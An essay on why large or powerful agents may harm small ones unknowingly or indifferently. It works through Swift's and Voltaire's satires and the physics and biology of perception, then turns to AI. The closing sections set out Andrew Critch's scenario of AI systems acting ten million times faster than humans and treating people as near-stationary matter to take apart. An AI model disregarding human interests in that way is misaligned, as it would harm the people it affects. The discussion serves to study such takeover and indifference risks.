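# Unwitting harm across differences of scale: why large or powerful agents may not notice, or care about, small ones

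## The problem as Swift and Voltaire set it out

Beings that differ greatly in size, speed or capability can have trouble perceiving each other, and the stronger may then injure or destroy the weaker without knowing it, or may know and not care. Two eighteenth-century satires explore both possibilities in detail. Jonathan Swift, in *Gulliver's Travels into Several Remote Nations of the World* (1726), sends an English ship's surgeon to live first among people a twelfth of his height and then among giants. Voltaire, in *Micromegas* (1752), brings two travellers from other worlds to an Earth whose inhabitants they cannot see. People who study powerful AI systems now ask whether those systems could harm humans in the same ways. In this report, the larger party is the side with the advantage in body size, speed or capability, and the smaller party is the other side. The scale gap is the ratio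 between them in whichever of the three is at issue.

### A reaper in a cornfield

In the second part of Swift's book, the surgeon Lemuel Gulliver is alone in Brobdingnag, where the people are roughly twelve times his height and the corn grows forty feet tall. Seven reapers enter the field, each carrying a hook as large as six scythes. Gulliver can barely squeeze between the stalks, gets stuck where wind and rain have flattened the crop, and lies down between two ridges. One of the reapers comes within ten yards. Gulliver expects the next step to crush him and screams as loud as he can. The reaper stops short ("the huge creature trod short"), looks around below him for some time, and finally sees Gulliver on the ground.

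To keep that foot from crushing Gulliver, the reaper must do four things. He must notice that something is there (detection) and identify it as a being with a mind or interests (recognition). Those interests must matter to him when he decides what to do (weight), and because they matter he must change what he is doing (restraint). A failure at any of these stages can kill Gulliver.

Swift does not present them in that order. The reaper stops because he hears a noise, before he has seen anything, and when he does see Gulliver he handles him as cautiously as a man picking up "a small dangerous animal" that might scratch or bite. Stopping saves Gulliver's life, but it is not yet restraint in the sense just given, because the reaper has no idea whom he is sparing. Recognition comes later and gradually. Held sixty feet up between a finger and thumb, Gulliver puts his hands together, speaks, groans,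 and turns his head towards his pinched sides. The reaper wonders at the articulate words, seems to grasp that he is causing pain, and puts Gulliver gently into the lappet of his coat, which is the first thing he does for Gulliver's sake.

His master, a farmer, needs more evidence. The farmer lifts Gulliver's coat with a straw, thinking it is a natural covering, and asks his men whether they have ever seen such a creature in the fields. Gulliver bows, kneels, makes speeches and offers a purse of gold before the farmer will believe that he is "a rational creature". At court Gulliver has to prove himself again. The king sees him lying on his front in the queen's hand and takes him for a splacnuck, a local animal about six feet long. When the king sees him walk upright, he supposes that Gulliver is a piece of clockwork. When Gulliver talks sense, the king suspects the farmer of teaching him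 a set of words to raise his price, and Gulliver's rational answers to further questions do not settle the matter. Three court scholars examine him with a magnifying glass and pronounce him a freak of nature. The king begins to think that their story might be true only after he has questioned the farmer in private and then confronted him with Gulliver and the farmer's young daughter. All of these people could see Gulliver easily, but they did not at first recognise what he was.

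Perceptual contact is the state in which each party can detect the other and take in its signals. It has to run both ways, and in the cornfield Gulliver's half of it is shaky too: when the farmer calls out above him, he takes the voice for thunder. Later the farmer's speech pierces his ears like a water-mill, the farmer has to bring an ear within two yards to hear the reply, and neither understands a word of the other's language. Groans and gestures had been enough for the reaper. (Swift simply gives his giants eyes and ears that work; whether physics would do so is another matter.)

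### Unwitting harm, indifference and malice

If the reaper had taken his next step, he would have killed Gulliver and gone on reaping. This would have been unwitting harm, which is harm that someone causes without knowing it. Swift also describes unwitting harm that does occur. On the shore of Lilliput, the country of the small people, Gulliver wakes to find himself tied to the ground with some forty of them walking up his body. He roars in astonishment and they run. Some hurt themselves jumping off his sides, which he learns only later, from others. Gulliver can also fail to notice what the small people do to him, even when they attack. When they shoot a flight of arrows into the air, he supposes that many fell on his body, "though I felt them not".

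The farmer in Brobdingnag is a different case. He shows Gulliver for money, to twelve sets of spectators on the first day, then in eighteen large towns on a ten-week journey to the capital, then ten times a day in the capital itself. Gulliver loses his appetite and shrinks almost to a skeleton. The farmer sees this, concludes that Gulliver will soon die, and resolves, in Gulliver's words, "to make as good a hand of me as he could". He accepted long ago that Gulliver can reason, but he is indifferent, which means that he knows of the harm and gives it no weight. Someone indifferent to a harm may still be protective in other ways. The farmer puts benches round the table so that nobody can touch Gulliver, but he does it "for his own interest".

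Swift uses Gulliver himself to illustrate malice, the desire to do harm. While the Lilliputians walk back and forth over his body, Gulliver is often tempted to seize forty or fifty of them "and dash them against the ground". He holds back partly from prudence, since their arrows had hurt and they might be able to do worse. But he also feels that his submissive behaviour amounted to a promise, and that he owes the duties of a guest to people who have fed him at such expense. Much later, when the court of Lilliput condemns him to lose his eyes, he reflects that he could easily pelt the capital to pieces with stones. He rejects the project "with horror", remembering his oath to the emperor and the emperor's favours to him. This is about the clearest case of restraint in the book, since Gulliver has the power, a motive, and full knowledge of what he would be destroying.

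The three should be kept separate because their remedies differ. A scream saved Gulliver in the field, but it would not have helped him at the farmer's, where everyone could already hear him. Appealing to the reaper's conscience would have been just as useless before the reaper had noticed him.

### Gulliver as the giant

In Lilliput, Gulliver has to be careful where he steps. The emperor's mathematicians measure him with a quadrant, find that he is twelve times their height, and calculate that he needs as much food as 1,724 Lilliputians. (The cube of twelve is 1,728.) Before the emperor frees him from his chains, Gulliver swears to a list of articles, several of which restrict how he moves around. He must keep to the principal high roads and may not walk or lie down "in a meadow or field of corn". On the roads he must take the utmost care not to trample on the emperor's subjects, their horses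 or their carriages, and he may not pick anyone up without their consent. He may enter the capital only by express order, after the inhabitants have had two hours' warning to stay indoors.

Swift then shows the rules in practice. A proclamation warns the city that Gulliver is coming. He steps over the western gate and goes sideways down the two main streets, which are five feet wide. He wears a short waistcoat without his coat, because the coat's skirts might damage the roofs and eaves. He looks out for stragglers, although everyone has strict orders to stay inside "at their own peril". He does not enter the lanes, which are a foot or so across. When the palace catches fire at midnight, Swift explains that Gulliver reaches it without treading on anybody because people had orders to clear the way and there was a moon.

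Gulliver knows that the Lilliputians are there and that they are people, and he wishes them well. He could still hurt them, because he can't always see who is under his feet. So the Lilliputians rely partly on rules that protect them even when he sees nobody. Much of the burden falls on them, since they are the ones who have to stay at home.

A larger party can also harm a smaller one just by eating, however carefully it steps. Reldresal, one of the emperor's secretaries, tells Gulliver that the philosophers of Lilliput doubt his stories of a world full of people his size, because a hundred such people "would in a short time destroy all the fruits and cattle" of the empire. The treasurer complains of the cost of feeding just one.

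After two years among the giants, Gulliver returns to England and sees people his own size as tiny. Riding home, he is afraid of trampling on every traveller he meets, and he shouts at them to stand out of the way so rudely that he nearly gets his head broken. When his daughter kneels to ask his blessing, he cannot see her until she gets up, because he has grown used to holding his head and eyes up towards faces sixty feet above him. Better eyesight would not have helped him notice her, and Swift attributes the failure to "the great power of habit and prejudice".

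### Two remarks about size

As Gulliver lies between the ridges waiting for the reapers, he remarks that human creatures are "more savage and cruel in proportion to their bulk", so he can expect only to be a mouthful for the first giant who catches him. He also remarks that "nothing is great or little otherwise than by comparison". The Lilliputians might come across a people as tiny to them as they were to him, and the giants might be just as small beside another people in some undiscovered part of the world.

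Together, the remarks imply that a man should become crueller when he lands among smaller people. If bulk exists only by comparison, cruelty in proportion to bulk must depend on the difference in scale, not on anybody's absolute size. Gulliver had already lived among smaller people in Lilliput, and he did not become crueller. When the emperor wanted to turn the enemy island of Blefuscu into a province, Gulliver refused to help bring "a free and brave people into slavery". The six-inch courtiers, meanwhile, planned to blind him and then secretly starve him. The king of Brobdingnag, a giant beside Gulliver, is also evidence against the remark about cruelty. After hearing the history of England, he calls the English "little odious vermin", but his contempt for small creatures does not remove his scruples. When Gulliver offers him the secret of gunpowder, which would make him absolute master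 of his own subjects, he recoils and says he would rather lose half his kingdom than know it.

Gulliver fears the giants because he knows how humans treat smaller creatures, which is a better reason than the giants' size. He expects the reaper to dash him to the ground "as we usually do any little hateful animal", and at the farmer's table, with a ten-year-old boy beside him, he remembers what children at home do to sparrows, rabbits, kittens and puppies.

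### Voltaire widens the gap

Swift was also making an argument about observation. *Natural Philosophy in Gulliver's Travels* (2026), an article on his quarrel with the experimental science of the Royal Society in London, calls Gulliver "a living thought experiment" that exposes weaknesses in the Society's assumptions. Voltaire builds his whole plot around observation. His traveller Micromegas, from a planet of the star Sirius, is 120,000 feet tall, and the companion who joins him on Saturn is 6,000 feet tall. Voltaire gives humans a height of five feet, so the travellers are 24,000 and 1,200 times as tall, and a human scream would not alert them.

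The two travellers land on the Baltic coast in July 1737, eat two mountains for lunch, and walk round the globe in thirty-six hours. The Saturnian complains that little pointed specks, which are more mountains, grate on his feet. Voltaire does not mention anyone living on the two mountains or in the travellers' path, and the two could not have noticed anyone there. They look for inhabitants by crouching, lying down and feeling about with their hands, but their eyes and hands cannot detect anything so small.

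The Saturnian decides at once that the planet is empty, because he has seen no one. Micromegas points out that he sees stars of the fiftieth magnitude that the Saturnian cannot, and asks whether that means those stars do not exist. The Saturnian protests that he felt around a lot. Micromegas answers that the Saturnian's senses are weak.

Probability theory makes the objection exact. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that the planet has inhabitants, and *d* the chance that a search would find them if they were there. After a search finds nothing, the chance that the planet has inhabitants is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.99, an empty result lowers the chance to about 0.01. If *d* is only 0.01, the chance falls to about 0.497, so the searcher has learned almost nothing. The Saturnian's chance of finding a five-foot creature with his fingers is far below 0.01.

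The Saturnian has another argument. The Earth is so badly made, with its crooked rivers and shapeless ponds, that nobody with good sense would want to live there. Micromegas replies that perhaps its inhabitants have no good sense, and that the Earth may look irregular to someone from Saturn because everything there runs in straight lines. The Saturnian assumes that everybody shares his idea of a fit place to live, a mistake he could make even with perfect eyesight and the best instruments.

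The dispute ends by luck when Micromegas breaks the thread of his diamond necklace and the cut of the stones turns out to make them excellent microscopes. Gulliver was also lucky to have a reaper within earshot, and neither author treats contact as automatic. The Saturnian looks through one of the diamonds, finds a whale in the Baltic, lifts it onto his thumbnail, and concludes that whales are the Earth's inhabitants. Micromegas examines the whale patiently and finds no reason to think that it has a soul. Finding the whale therefore gives the travellers evidence for the false belief that the Earth has life but no minds.

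Next they see an object as big as the whale, a ship bringing a party of philosophers home from the Arctic Circle. Micromegas picks it up between two fingers, taking care not to crush it, and the Saturnian remarks that this is a very different animal from the first. Like the reaper, Micromegas is gentle before he recognizes what he is holding. The passengers, who believe a hurricane has thrown them onto a rock, climb down onto his hand. One of them drives a steel-tipped pole into his finger, and Micromegas feels a tickle.

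With some skill at the microscope, Micromegas makes out the men, stooping and carrying loads. The Saturnian, who had been too sceptical, now becomes too credulous and is sure that he has caught them mating. Micromegas sees that they are talking, but the Saturnian denies it. He hears nothing, so he concludes that they do not speak. To speak they would have to think, to think they would need something like a soul, and he finds the idea of a soul in a creature of that size absurd. His argument relies on a prejudice about size and mistakes the limits of his hearing for facts about the men, just as he had earlier thought the planet empty because of the limits of his sight.

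To hear the crew, Micromegas cuts his nails and makes a funnel from a thumbnail paring, wide enough at one end to surround the ship and narrow enough at the other to fit his ear. Within a few hours he can follow their French. The giants' voices would deafen the men without conveying a word, so the giants reply softly through toothpicks whose points come down near the ship. The giants have to make both devices, one for listening and one for speaking.

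At first the humans cannot tell who is speaking. The chaplain recites exorcisms and the philosophers construct systems. But once they know where to look, they are better able than the giants to measure the other side. One of them, offended by the question whether he has a soul, uses triangulation to measure the Saturnian and announces that the giant is a thousand fathoms tall. In triangulation, a surveyor measures a baseline of length *b* and the angles α and β between it and the lines of sight from its two ends. The distance from the first end to the target is then *b* sin β / sin(α + β), and an angle of elevation gives the height. The Saturnian is astounded, because he can see his surveyor only through a microscope and has no idea how tall the surveyor is. Micromegas lies down, and the philosophers measure him too, at 120,000 feet.

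In this encounter, the humans have better information than the giants. Their measurement also does more than their scurrying did to make the giants recognize their intelligence. Micromegas concludes that one must not judge anything by its apparent size. The Saturnian asks the humans some questions about astronomy, and when they answer correctly, he is tempted to accuse them of witchcraft, though fifteen minutes earlier he had denied that they had souls.

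Being recognised also carries a risk. Micromegas supposes that beings with so little matter must spend their lives in thought and love. One of the philosophers replies that, at that moment, 100,000 madmen in hats are killing 100,000 in turbans, or being killed by them, for a few heaps of mud. Voltaire means the Russo-Turkish war of 1736 to 1739. The news makes Micromegas want "to take three steps and crush this whole anthill of ridiculous assassins". While he thought the Earth was empty, he might have trodden on both armies by accident, but hearing about the war gives him a reason to do it deliberately. The philosopher talks him out of it by arguing that the soldiers will perish soon enough without his help, and that the people who deserve punishment are the rulers who order massacres from their offices while digesting their dinners. Micromegas feels pity instead. He heard the provocation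 and the argument for mercy through the same nail paring, and a less patient giant might have stopped listening before the argument came.

Voltaire adds one more accident, after the giants have talked with the crew for some time and grown rather fond of them. A theologian on the ship tells the giants that they, their worlds and their suns exist for the sake of mankind. They laugh so hard that the ship drops off Micromegas's fingernail into the Saturnian's trouser pocket, and they have to search for a long while to find it.

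### The question for AI

With machines, the difference of scale is in capability and speed rather than size. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to complete a task rather than only answering questions. It may, for instance, write a program, run it and act on the result. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The familiar comparison of humans to ants in the path of a building project is about superintelligent agents. Unlike Voltaire's travellers, such a system could hardly believe the planet empty, since people would have built it and it would probably have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. But Gulliver knew about the Lilliputians and still needed a proclamation to clear the street so that he would not step on them. Would a far more capable system fail to notice us, as the Saturnian did, or would it notice us and not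 care, like the farmer?

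## What a large body can see, hear and feel of a small one

Detection, the first of the four steps, depends on how much the larger party's senses can pick up from the smaller one. For sight, the relevant measure is angular size, the angle an object fills at the eye. For a small or distant object, this is about *h*/*d* radians, where *h* is the object's height and *d* is its distance. A radian is about 57 degrees, a degree is 60 arcminutes, and an arcminute is 60 arcseconds. The full moon is about 30 arcminutes across.

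Visual acuity is the smallest angle at which an eye can separate two points. The usual figure for humans, one arcminute, comes from the optician's chart, where the letters on the 20/20 line are five arcminutes tall and have details one arcminute wide. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, found that this figure is too coarse. They sat 18 people in front of a screen that slid towards and away from them on rails, and measured the finest pattern each could reliably detect. The average was 94 pixels per degree, which makes each pixel 0.64 arcminutes wide. The difference hardly changes what Gulliver could see, but it does change what Micromegas could see.

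### Gulliver and Micromegas look down

A Lilliputian is half a foot tall, and Gulliver's eyes are about five and a half feet above the ground. A Lilliputian lying at his feet therefore spans about 0.09 radians, or 5 degrees, of his view, which is ten times the apparent width of the moon and some 300 times the usual limit of acuity. One standing upright directly below him shows only a hat and shoulders, perhaps an inch and a half across, but these still span about 80 arcminutes. Gulliver's eyesight is not good, and Swift gives him spectacles, but even with acuity ten times worse than normal he could easily see a Lilliputian in either position.

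At a ratio of twelve to one, then, where the larger party is looking matters much more. People who look straight ahead can see down to roughly 70 degrees below the horizontal. From Gulliver's height, that line meets the ground two feet in front of him, so he cannot see the people his next step is most likely to hit. He also fails to notice three thousand soldiers surrounding him with bows at the ready while he hands over his sword, because he is watching the emperor.

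From Micromegas's full height of 120,000 feet, a five-foot human would span 8.6 arcseconds, too little for any human eye to resolve. In *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola*, researchers optically corrected the blur in the eyes of 16 people, who could then resolve between 20.6 and 28.5 arcseconds. People can detect stars that appear far smaller than this, but only because stars are bright against a dark sky. From Micromegas's height, a man in black lying on snow would darken a patch one arcminute square by about 0.6 per cent, less than the roughly 1 per cent that people need, at best, to notice a difference.

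Voltaire's travellers also crouch and lie down to look. A person can focus comfortably on something about 25 centimetres away. The equivalent for Micromegas, at 24,000 times the distance, is 6 kilometres. From there a human fills 0.87 arcminutes, just under the customary limit and just over the average that Ashraf and colleagues measured, so he might have noticed a shapeless speck. A human would look to him as a speck 0.06 millimetres long, about the width of a hair, looks to us.

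| Who looks, and from where | What they look at | Distance | Angular size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulliver, standing | Lilliputian, 6 inches | 5.5 feet | about 310 arcminutes |
| The Saturnian, from full height | human, 5 feet | 6,000 feet | 2.9 arcminutes |
| Micromegas, from full height | human, 5 feet | 120,000 feet | 0.14 arcminutes |
| Micromegas, as close as he can focus | human, 5 feet | 19,700 feet | 0.87 arcminutes |

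With human acuity, the Saturnian could have seen people as dots without bending down, but Voltaire has him use a microscope to find even a whale. Voltaire must have given his giants worse eyes for their size than ours.

Real eyes that size could be far better than ours. Light spreads slightly when it passes through an opening, an effect called diffraction, so even a perfect lens cannot separate two points closer than about 1.22 λ/*D* radians, where λ is the wavelength and *D* the width of the opening. For green light (550 nanometres) and a pupil of 3 millimetres, the limit is 0.77 arcminutes, close to what people actually achieve. If Micromegas's pupil is 24,000 times as wide, it measures about 70 metres, and from his full height he could separate two points on the ground a third of a millimetre apart. Shimmering air would blur some of this detail, but he could still easily see a person,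 since even a 16-millimetre pupil would be enough to make one out from that height.

A person looking at the ground beside their own feet can also resolve about a third of a millimetre. Diffraction limits the finest detail an eye can separate at ground level to 1.22 times the wavelength of light, multiplied by the eye's height and divided by the pupil's width. If the whole body grows in proportion, the height and the width grow by the same factor and the limit stays the same, which is why the two figures match. As far as diffraction goes, a giant of any height with eyes in proportion sees the ground as sharply as we do.

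### Eyes in real animals

Whether a giant would benefit from such a pupil depends on its retina. J. B. S. Haldane's *On Being the Right Size* (1926, reprinted 2007) explains why. The retina is a mosaic of light-sensitive cells, the rods and cones, and an eye can tell two points apart only if their images fall on separate cells. The smallest angle it can resolve is therefore about the width of a cell divided by the eye's focal length. If every part of a human eye, including the cells, grew 24,000 times, each cone would be about 6 centimetres across and acuity would not change. If the cells kept their size and the larger eye held more of them, acuity would improve in proportion to the eye's length.

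Haldane argued that animals' eyes differ in the second way. A mouse's rods and cones are not much smaller than ours, and so it has far fewer of them and could not tell one human face from another at six feet. Making the cells much smaller would not help, since no eye can form a definite image finer than a wavelength of light. (Haldane's count of half a million cells in a human eye is far too low, since there are more than a hundred million, but his argument does not depend on it.)

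Later measurements support him. Veilleux and Kirk (2014), in *Visual Acuity in Mammals*, compared 91 species. They expressed acuity in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of black and white stripes that an animal can distinguish within one degree, so an acuity of one arcminute is 30 cycles per degree. If acuity rises in proportion to eye length, a plot of log acuity against log eye length has a slope of 1. The slope was 0.97 for the 42 species with behavioural measurements of acuity and 1.09 for the 49 with anatomical estimates. The behavioural figure is better evidence, because the anatomical estimates use eye length in the calculation. Richard Kiltie had found a similar relationship in 17 species in 2000.

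However, eye length explains only about 35 per cent of the variation in acuity measured by behavioural tests. Echolocating bats had a median of 0.6 cycles per degree, and the group of primates that includes monkeys and apes had 46. A giraffe reaches 25.5. For an eye 24 millimetres long, about the length of a human eye, the line that Veilleux and Kirk fitted to all 91 species predicts between seven and eight cycles per degree, but human acuity is at least four times that. Caves, Brandley and Johnsen (2018) likewise concluded in *Visual Acuity and the Evolution of Signals* that most animals have much lower acuity than humans. They compiled estimates for roughly 600 species and, as EarthSky reported, found a 10,000-fold range with humans near the top. A giant with only human acuity would therefore still see finer detail than most animals. These figures describe the detail the eye supplies. Caves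 told Duke Today (2018) that the brain may then sharpen edges or make some things easier to detect.

A large animal does not always have proportionately large eyes. *Ecological and morphological correlates of visual acuity in birds* (Caves, Fernández-Juricic and Kelley, 2024) found that eye size predicted acuity across 94 species. The way a bird forages also predicted acuity, with species that spot their food from far away seeing more sharply. But larger birds tend to have smaller eyes relative to their bodies. *The scaling of eye size with body mass in birds* (Brooke, Hanley and Laughlin, 1999) reports that eye mass rises as body mass to the power 0.68. Haldane remarked that the eyes of whales and elephants are little larger than ours.

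If Micromegas's eyes followed the rule for birds, they would be about 950 times as long as a human's, with pupils about 3 metres wide, and he could see something a centimetre across from his full height. Brooke and colleagues' birds weighed between 6 grams and 11 kilograms, so this is a wild extrapolation. If his species instead had small eyes for its size, as whales do, he could not see people at all. Both are physically possible, so if he can't see people, it is because of how his species happens to be built.

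The same reasoning applies to the Lilliputians. Swift claims that they see "with great exactness, but at no great distance", and he has Gulliver watch a girl threading a needle with silk, both too small for him to see. Diffraction would limit a human pupil shrunk to a twelfth of its width to a resolution of about 9 arcminutes. A Lilliputian would then lose sight of another Lilliputian at around 190 feet, whereas Gulliver, with normal acuity, could see the same person as a dot at 1,700 feet. Swift is therefore right about distance, but he overstates how well they see close up. At three-quarters of an inch, which is nine inches on their scale, a Lilliputian could separate points a twentieth of a millimetre apart, no better than a person can at nine inches. The girl would have to hold the needle even closer, or have eyes that are large for her head, as small animals generally do.

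### Touch

In the nineteenth century the German physiologist Ernst Weber found that people notice a change in a weight they are holding only when it reaches a roughly constant fraction of that weight, about 2 per cent for lifted weights. A Lilliputian with human proportions weighs 1/1,728 of what Gulliver weighs, or 0.06 per cent. About 35 of them would have to climb onto him before he noticed a change in the weight his legs carry. The five unruly Lilliputians he puts in his coat pocket add only 0.3 per cent.

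Weber's law describes changes to an existing load, and it becomes unreliable when that load is very small. A Lilliputian would weigh about 40 grams, as much as a large mouse, and anyone would notice a mouse walking up their leg. Swift's Gulliver notices the first Lilliputian this way. He also feels the Lilliputians' arrows prick his hand like needles, because each concentrates its small force on a tiny area of skin. But he can feel something without knowing who caused it. When an officer of the guard pushes a half-pike up his nostril while he is asleep, he wakes with a violent sneeze and doesn't learn why until three weeks later.

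At the ratio of sizes in Voltaire's story, Micromegas should not feel a human's touch at all, though Voltaire has him feel a tickle. A human would weigh as much to him as five billionths of a gram weighs to us, which is about the weight of a grain of pollen. The dead outer skin on a human fingertip is a few tenths of a millimetre thick. On his finger it would be several metres thick, too thick for a steel-tipped pole to reach a nerve.

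Even a sensitive sole would do little for somebody underfoot, because by the time the foot feels anything it has already come down.

### Hearing

Sound can reach someone who is looking the other way. The reaper heard Gulliver before he saw him, and then had to search the ground. Heffner and Heffner (2016) argue in *The Evolution of Mammalian Sound Localization* that mammals locate sounds mainly in order to point their eyes at the source. Species that see sharply only in a narrow part of their field of view need to locate sounds accurately to do this, and they can. Humans and elephants can place a sound to within one or two degrees. Cattle, which see about equally well along the whole horizon, can place it only to within about 30 degrees.

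An animal can't hear a scream whose frequencies lie outside its hearing range. Mammals with small heads tend to hear higher frequencies than mammals with large ones. One way to locate a sound is to compare its loudness at the two ears, which works only if the head blocks some of the sound. Long waves bend round a small head almost undiminished, so a small animal has to hear shorter waves, which have higher frequencies, to locate sounds this way. Among 69 species, Heffner and Heffner found a correlation of −0.79 between the highest frequency an animal hears at a moderate volume and the size of its head, measured as the time sound takes to travel round it. For humans, the highest frequency is 17.6 kilohertz.

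An elephant in a Kansas zoo had a much lower hearing limit. Heffner and Heffner (1981), in *Functional interaural distance and high-frequency hearing in the elephant*, trained her to press one button with her trunk when she heard a tone and another when she did not. She could hear up to 10.5 kilohertz at the same volume, but above 12 kilohertz she did not respond even to very loud tones. Size makes no such difference within a species, since St Bernards and Chihuahuas hear equally high frequencies. A single enlarged man would therefore not necessarily lose his high-frequency hearing, but a species of giants probably would have. The reaper could lose much of that range and still hear a human scream, because most of a scream's energy lies below 5 kilohertz, which an elephant hears easily.

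Gulliver would have more trouble with Lilliputian speech. Vowels differ in the resonances of the vocal tract. A full-sized vocal tract behaves roughly like a tube 17 centimetres long, closed at one end, and resonates near 500, 1,500 and 2,500 hertz. A tube a twelfth as long resonates near 6,000, 18,000 and 30,000 hertz, and Gulliver could hear only the first of these. The Lilliputians' voices would therefore sound shrill, as Swift says, but not "distinct", as he also says.

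People and mice can live in the same kitchen for years and not hear most of each other's vocal sounds. Heffner and Masterton (1980), in *Hearing in Glires*, a study of rodents and rabbits, found that a feral house mouse hears from about 2.3 to 90 kilohertz, so it misses most of the human voice. Many of the calls mice make to each other are too high for people to hear. Good hearing at high frequencies seems to rule out good hearing at low ones in most land mammals, although the kangaroo rat, which is also small, hears down to 50 hertz.

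The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) used the word Umwelt for the world as a species perceives it. His best-known example is the tick, which waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, drops, and then uses warmth and touch to find a bare patch where it can feed. The tick's Umwelt does not include the mammal's colour or voice. Having more senses does not guarantee that a large being will notice a small one. In Voltaire's Micromégas, the Saturnians have 72 senses and the people of Sirius almost a thousand, but the travellers from these worlds cannot see humans without a microscope.

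### What an instrument can change

Most of these limits come from the body, and instruments can remove them. With binoculars that magnify seven times, Micromegas standing at his full height would see a human as one arcminute tall. An ordinary kitchen scale can register a Lilliputian's weight. Light limits what can be seen only for things about as small as its wavelength, which is roughly half a thousandth of a millimetre, and a human is nearly three million wavelengths tall.

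However, an instrument has to address the particular limit of the observer's senses. Micromegas's fingernail funnel makes sounds louder but does not lower their pitch. If he heard frequencies 24,000 times lower than we do, a man's voice at 120 hertz would be as high for him as 2.9 megahertz is for us, which is in the range of a hospital ultrasound scanner. He would need a device that lowers the frequency, like the detectors naturalists use to listen to bats.

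Magnification also narrows the view. Seven-power binoculars typically show a circle about 7 degrees wide, which from 120,000 feet covers about 16 square kilometres. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. Micromegas, who walked round the globe in thirty-six hours, would need more than three months to examine all of that land, even if he looked at a new patch every second without sleeping.

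## Beings that live at different speeds

A creature can also fail to notice another because it lives too slowly to see the other one. Neuroscience Of's *The Psychology of Connecting to Deep Time* describes a lecture from the 1860s in which the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer asked how nature would look to people who perceived time at a different rate. William James (1890) summarised von Baer's calculations in *The Principles of Psychology*. By James's count, we can distinguish about ten events in a second. If a being could distinguish 10,000, and its whole life held as many impressions as ours, it would live for less than a month. If it were born in winter, it would know about summer only as we know about the Carboniferous era. The sun would seem to stand still, and the being would have to infer that animals move because it couldn't see them moving.

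A being that took in a thousandth of what we take in per second would have the opposite problem. It could see a forest clearly but would miss every animal in it, because animals would move too fast to see, like bullets in flight. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second would appear to move at 1,400 metres a second, which is faster than most rifle bullets. Mushrooms would seem to appear instantly. James wrote that seasons would pass like quarters of an hour, but this is too short, since three months would feel like about two hours at this ratio.

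Voltaire's giants live much longer than humans but not more slowly, and Micromegas talks with the human philosophers at their own pace. The Saturnian expects to live about 15,000 years, and Micromegas 700 times as long. If Micromegas's life held only as many impressions as a human's, he would live some 130,000 times more slowly, and a five-minute speech would seem to him to last about two thousandths of a second.

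### How fast animals see

James thought it would be rash to deny that such extremes exist somewhere in the animal kingdom. Biologists have since measured one part of the matter, the flicker fusion frequency, which is the rate above which a flashing light looks steady to an animal. Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, collected values for 34 vertebrate species. Some came from animals trained to respond to flicker, others from electrodes that picked up the retina's response. The values ran from 14 hertz in the European eel to 120 in a ground squirrel, with humans at 60. The model that fitted them best was

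*F* = 118.6 + 13.2 log₁₀ *q* − 0.0002 *M* − 41.1 *L*

where *F* is the flicker fusion frequency in hertz, *q* the resting metabolic rate in watts per gram, *M* the body mass in grams, and *L* is 1 for animals active in dim light and 0 for the rest. Ten extra kilograms cost an animal 2 hertz, a tenfold rise in metabolic rate adds 13, and a life in dim light takes away 41. Healy and colleagues suggest that a heavy body cannot turn quickly enough to make use of fast vision, so evolution does not pay for it. They also raise the possibility that small animals signal to each other in flashes too quick for their larger predators to see.

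The effect of size is less certain than the formula suggests. Of the 34 species, 27 weigh less than 15 kilograms, and among those the mass term makes a difference of less than 3 hertz. The evidence for the effect therefore comes largely from the other seven species, three of which are sea turtles. The formula also can't be extended to giants, because it gives an impossible flicker fusion frequency of around minus 23,000 hertz for a man of Brobdingnag, who would weigh about 116 tonnes.

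Later work has shifted the emphasis from size to way of life. Boström, Dimitrova and colleagues (2016), in *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds*, trained wild blue tits and two species of flycatcher to find food by telling a flickering lamp from a steady one. Healy's model predicted that these birds would stop seeing the flicker at 95 to 97 hertz, but their averages were between 128 and 138. Lafitte, Sordello and colleagues (2022), in *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, reviewed 200 values for 156 species and found no significant effect of body size, though animals active in dim light again had slower vision. Their test of size used only 79 of the values, sorted the animals into five broad classes and left out insects and crustaceans, so it could have missed a modest effect. The largest comparison so far, published in February 2026, covered 237 species. Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals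 "see the world" more quickly than others* (2026) reports that flying animals had values about twice as high as the others, and that animals that chase fast prey had faster vision than grazers. Size still mattered in water, where smaller and more agile species tend to have faster vision.

All these numbers depend on the method. *Critical flicker fusion frequency* (2025) notes that reported values for humans alone range from about 10 to 90 hertz. Fast vision also does not prove that an animal experiences a second as long. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, treats the subjective experience of time as a separate matter, and one of its reports estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that this experience differs between animals in morally relevant ways. Researchers covered by The Debrief (2026) want to replace the single number with a "timescape", which would include how an animal remembers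 and interprets what it senses.

Even so, the measurements put a rough limit on differences in speed between animals. The heaviest species in Healy's table weighs 1.7 million times as much as the lightest, but the quickest eye is less than nine times as fast as the slowest. Lafitte and colleagues' full range is wider, from a snail at 0.57 hertz to a beetle at 300 or more. However, the beetle's figure comes from a pit organ, and the people who measured it admitted it was inaccurate. The differences among vertebrates are far smaller than von Baer's factor of a thousand.

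### Ten million times, or a hundred

Machines could open a much wider gap. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch asks people to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting 10 million times faster than humans. The figure comes from dividing a computer chip's billion cycles a second by the roughly one hundred times a second a neuron can fire. To illustrate this, Critch shows a slow-motion film of people hardly moving on a railway platform, though one viewer calculated that the film slows them down only about 26 times. To the AI systems, humans would be "nearly-stationary" objects, like plants or rocks, that could be taken apart for fuel or carbon. Critch adds that our own civilisation shows little regard for plants, wildlife or insects.

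The comparison with plants is a fair description of the difference in speed. To a mind running 10 million times faster than a human's, a person walking briskly would appear to advance about 12 millimetres a day, roughly as fast as a lawn grows in a good spring. But the fast minds in this picture have already found the humans and know what they are made of, so the danger is indifference. There are also arguments for expecting indifference that don't depend on speed.

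Critch's readers raised several objections, one of which was heat. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a machine carried out the same steps 10 million times faster, at the same energy per step, it would need 200 megawatts, about the output of a small power station, and would have to shed all of it as heat. At 100 times human speed it would need 2 kilowatts, about as much as a kettle. Several readers found 100 much more believable, and one of them added that the argument mostly holds at that speed. Another pointed out that not every part of a mind needs to run fast. A small, quick program could handle urgent tasks, much as a fly evades a human hand with very little brain.

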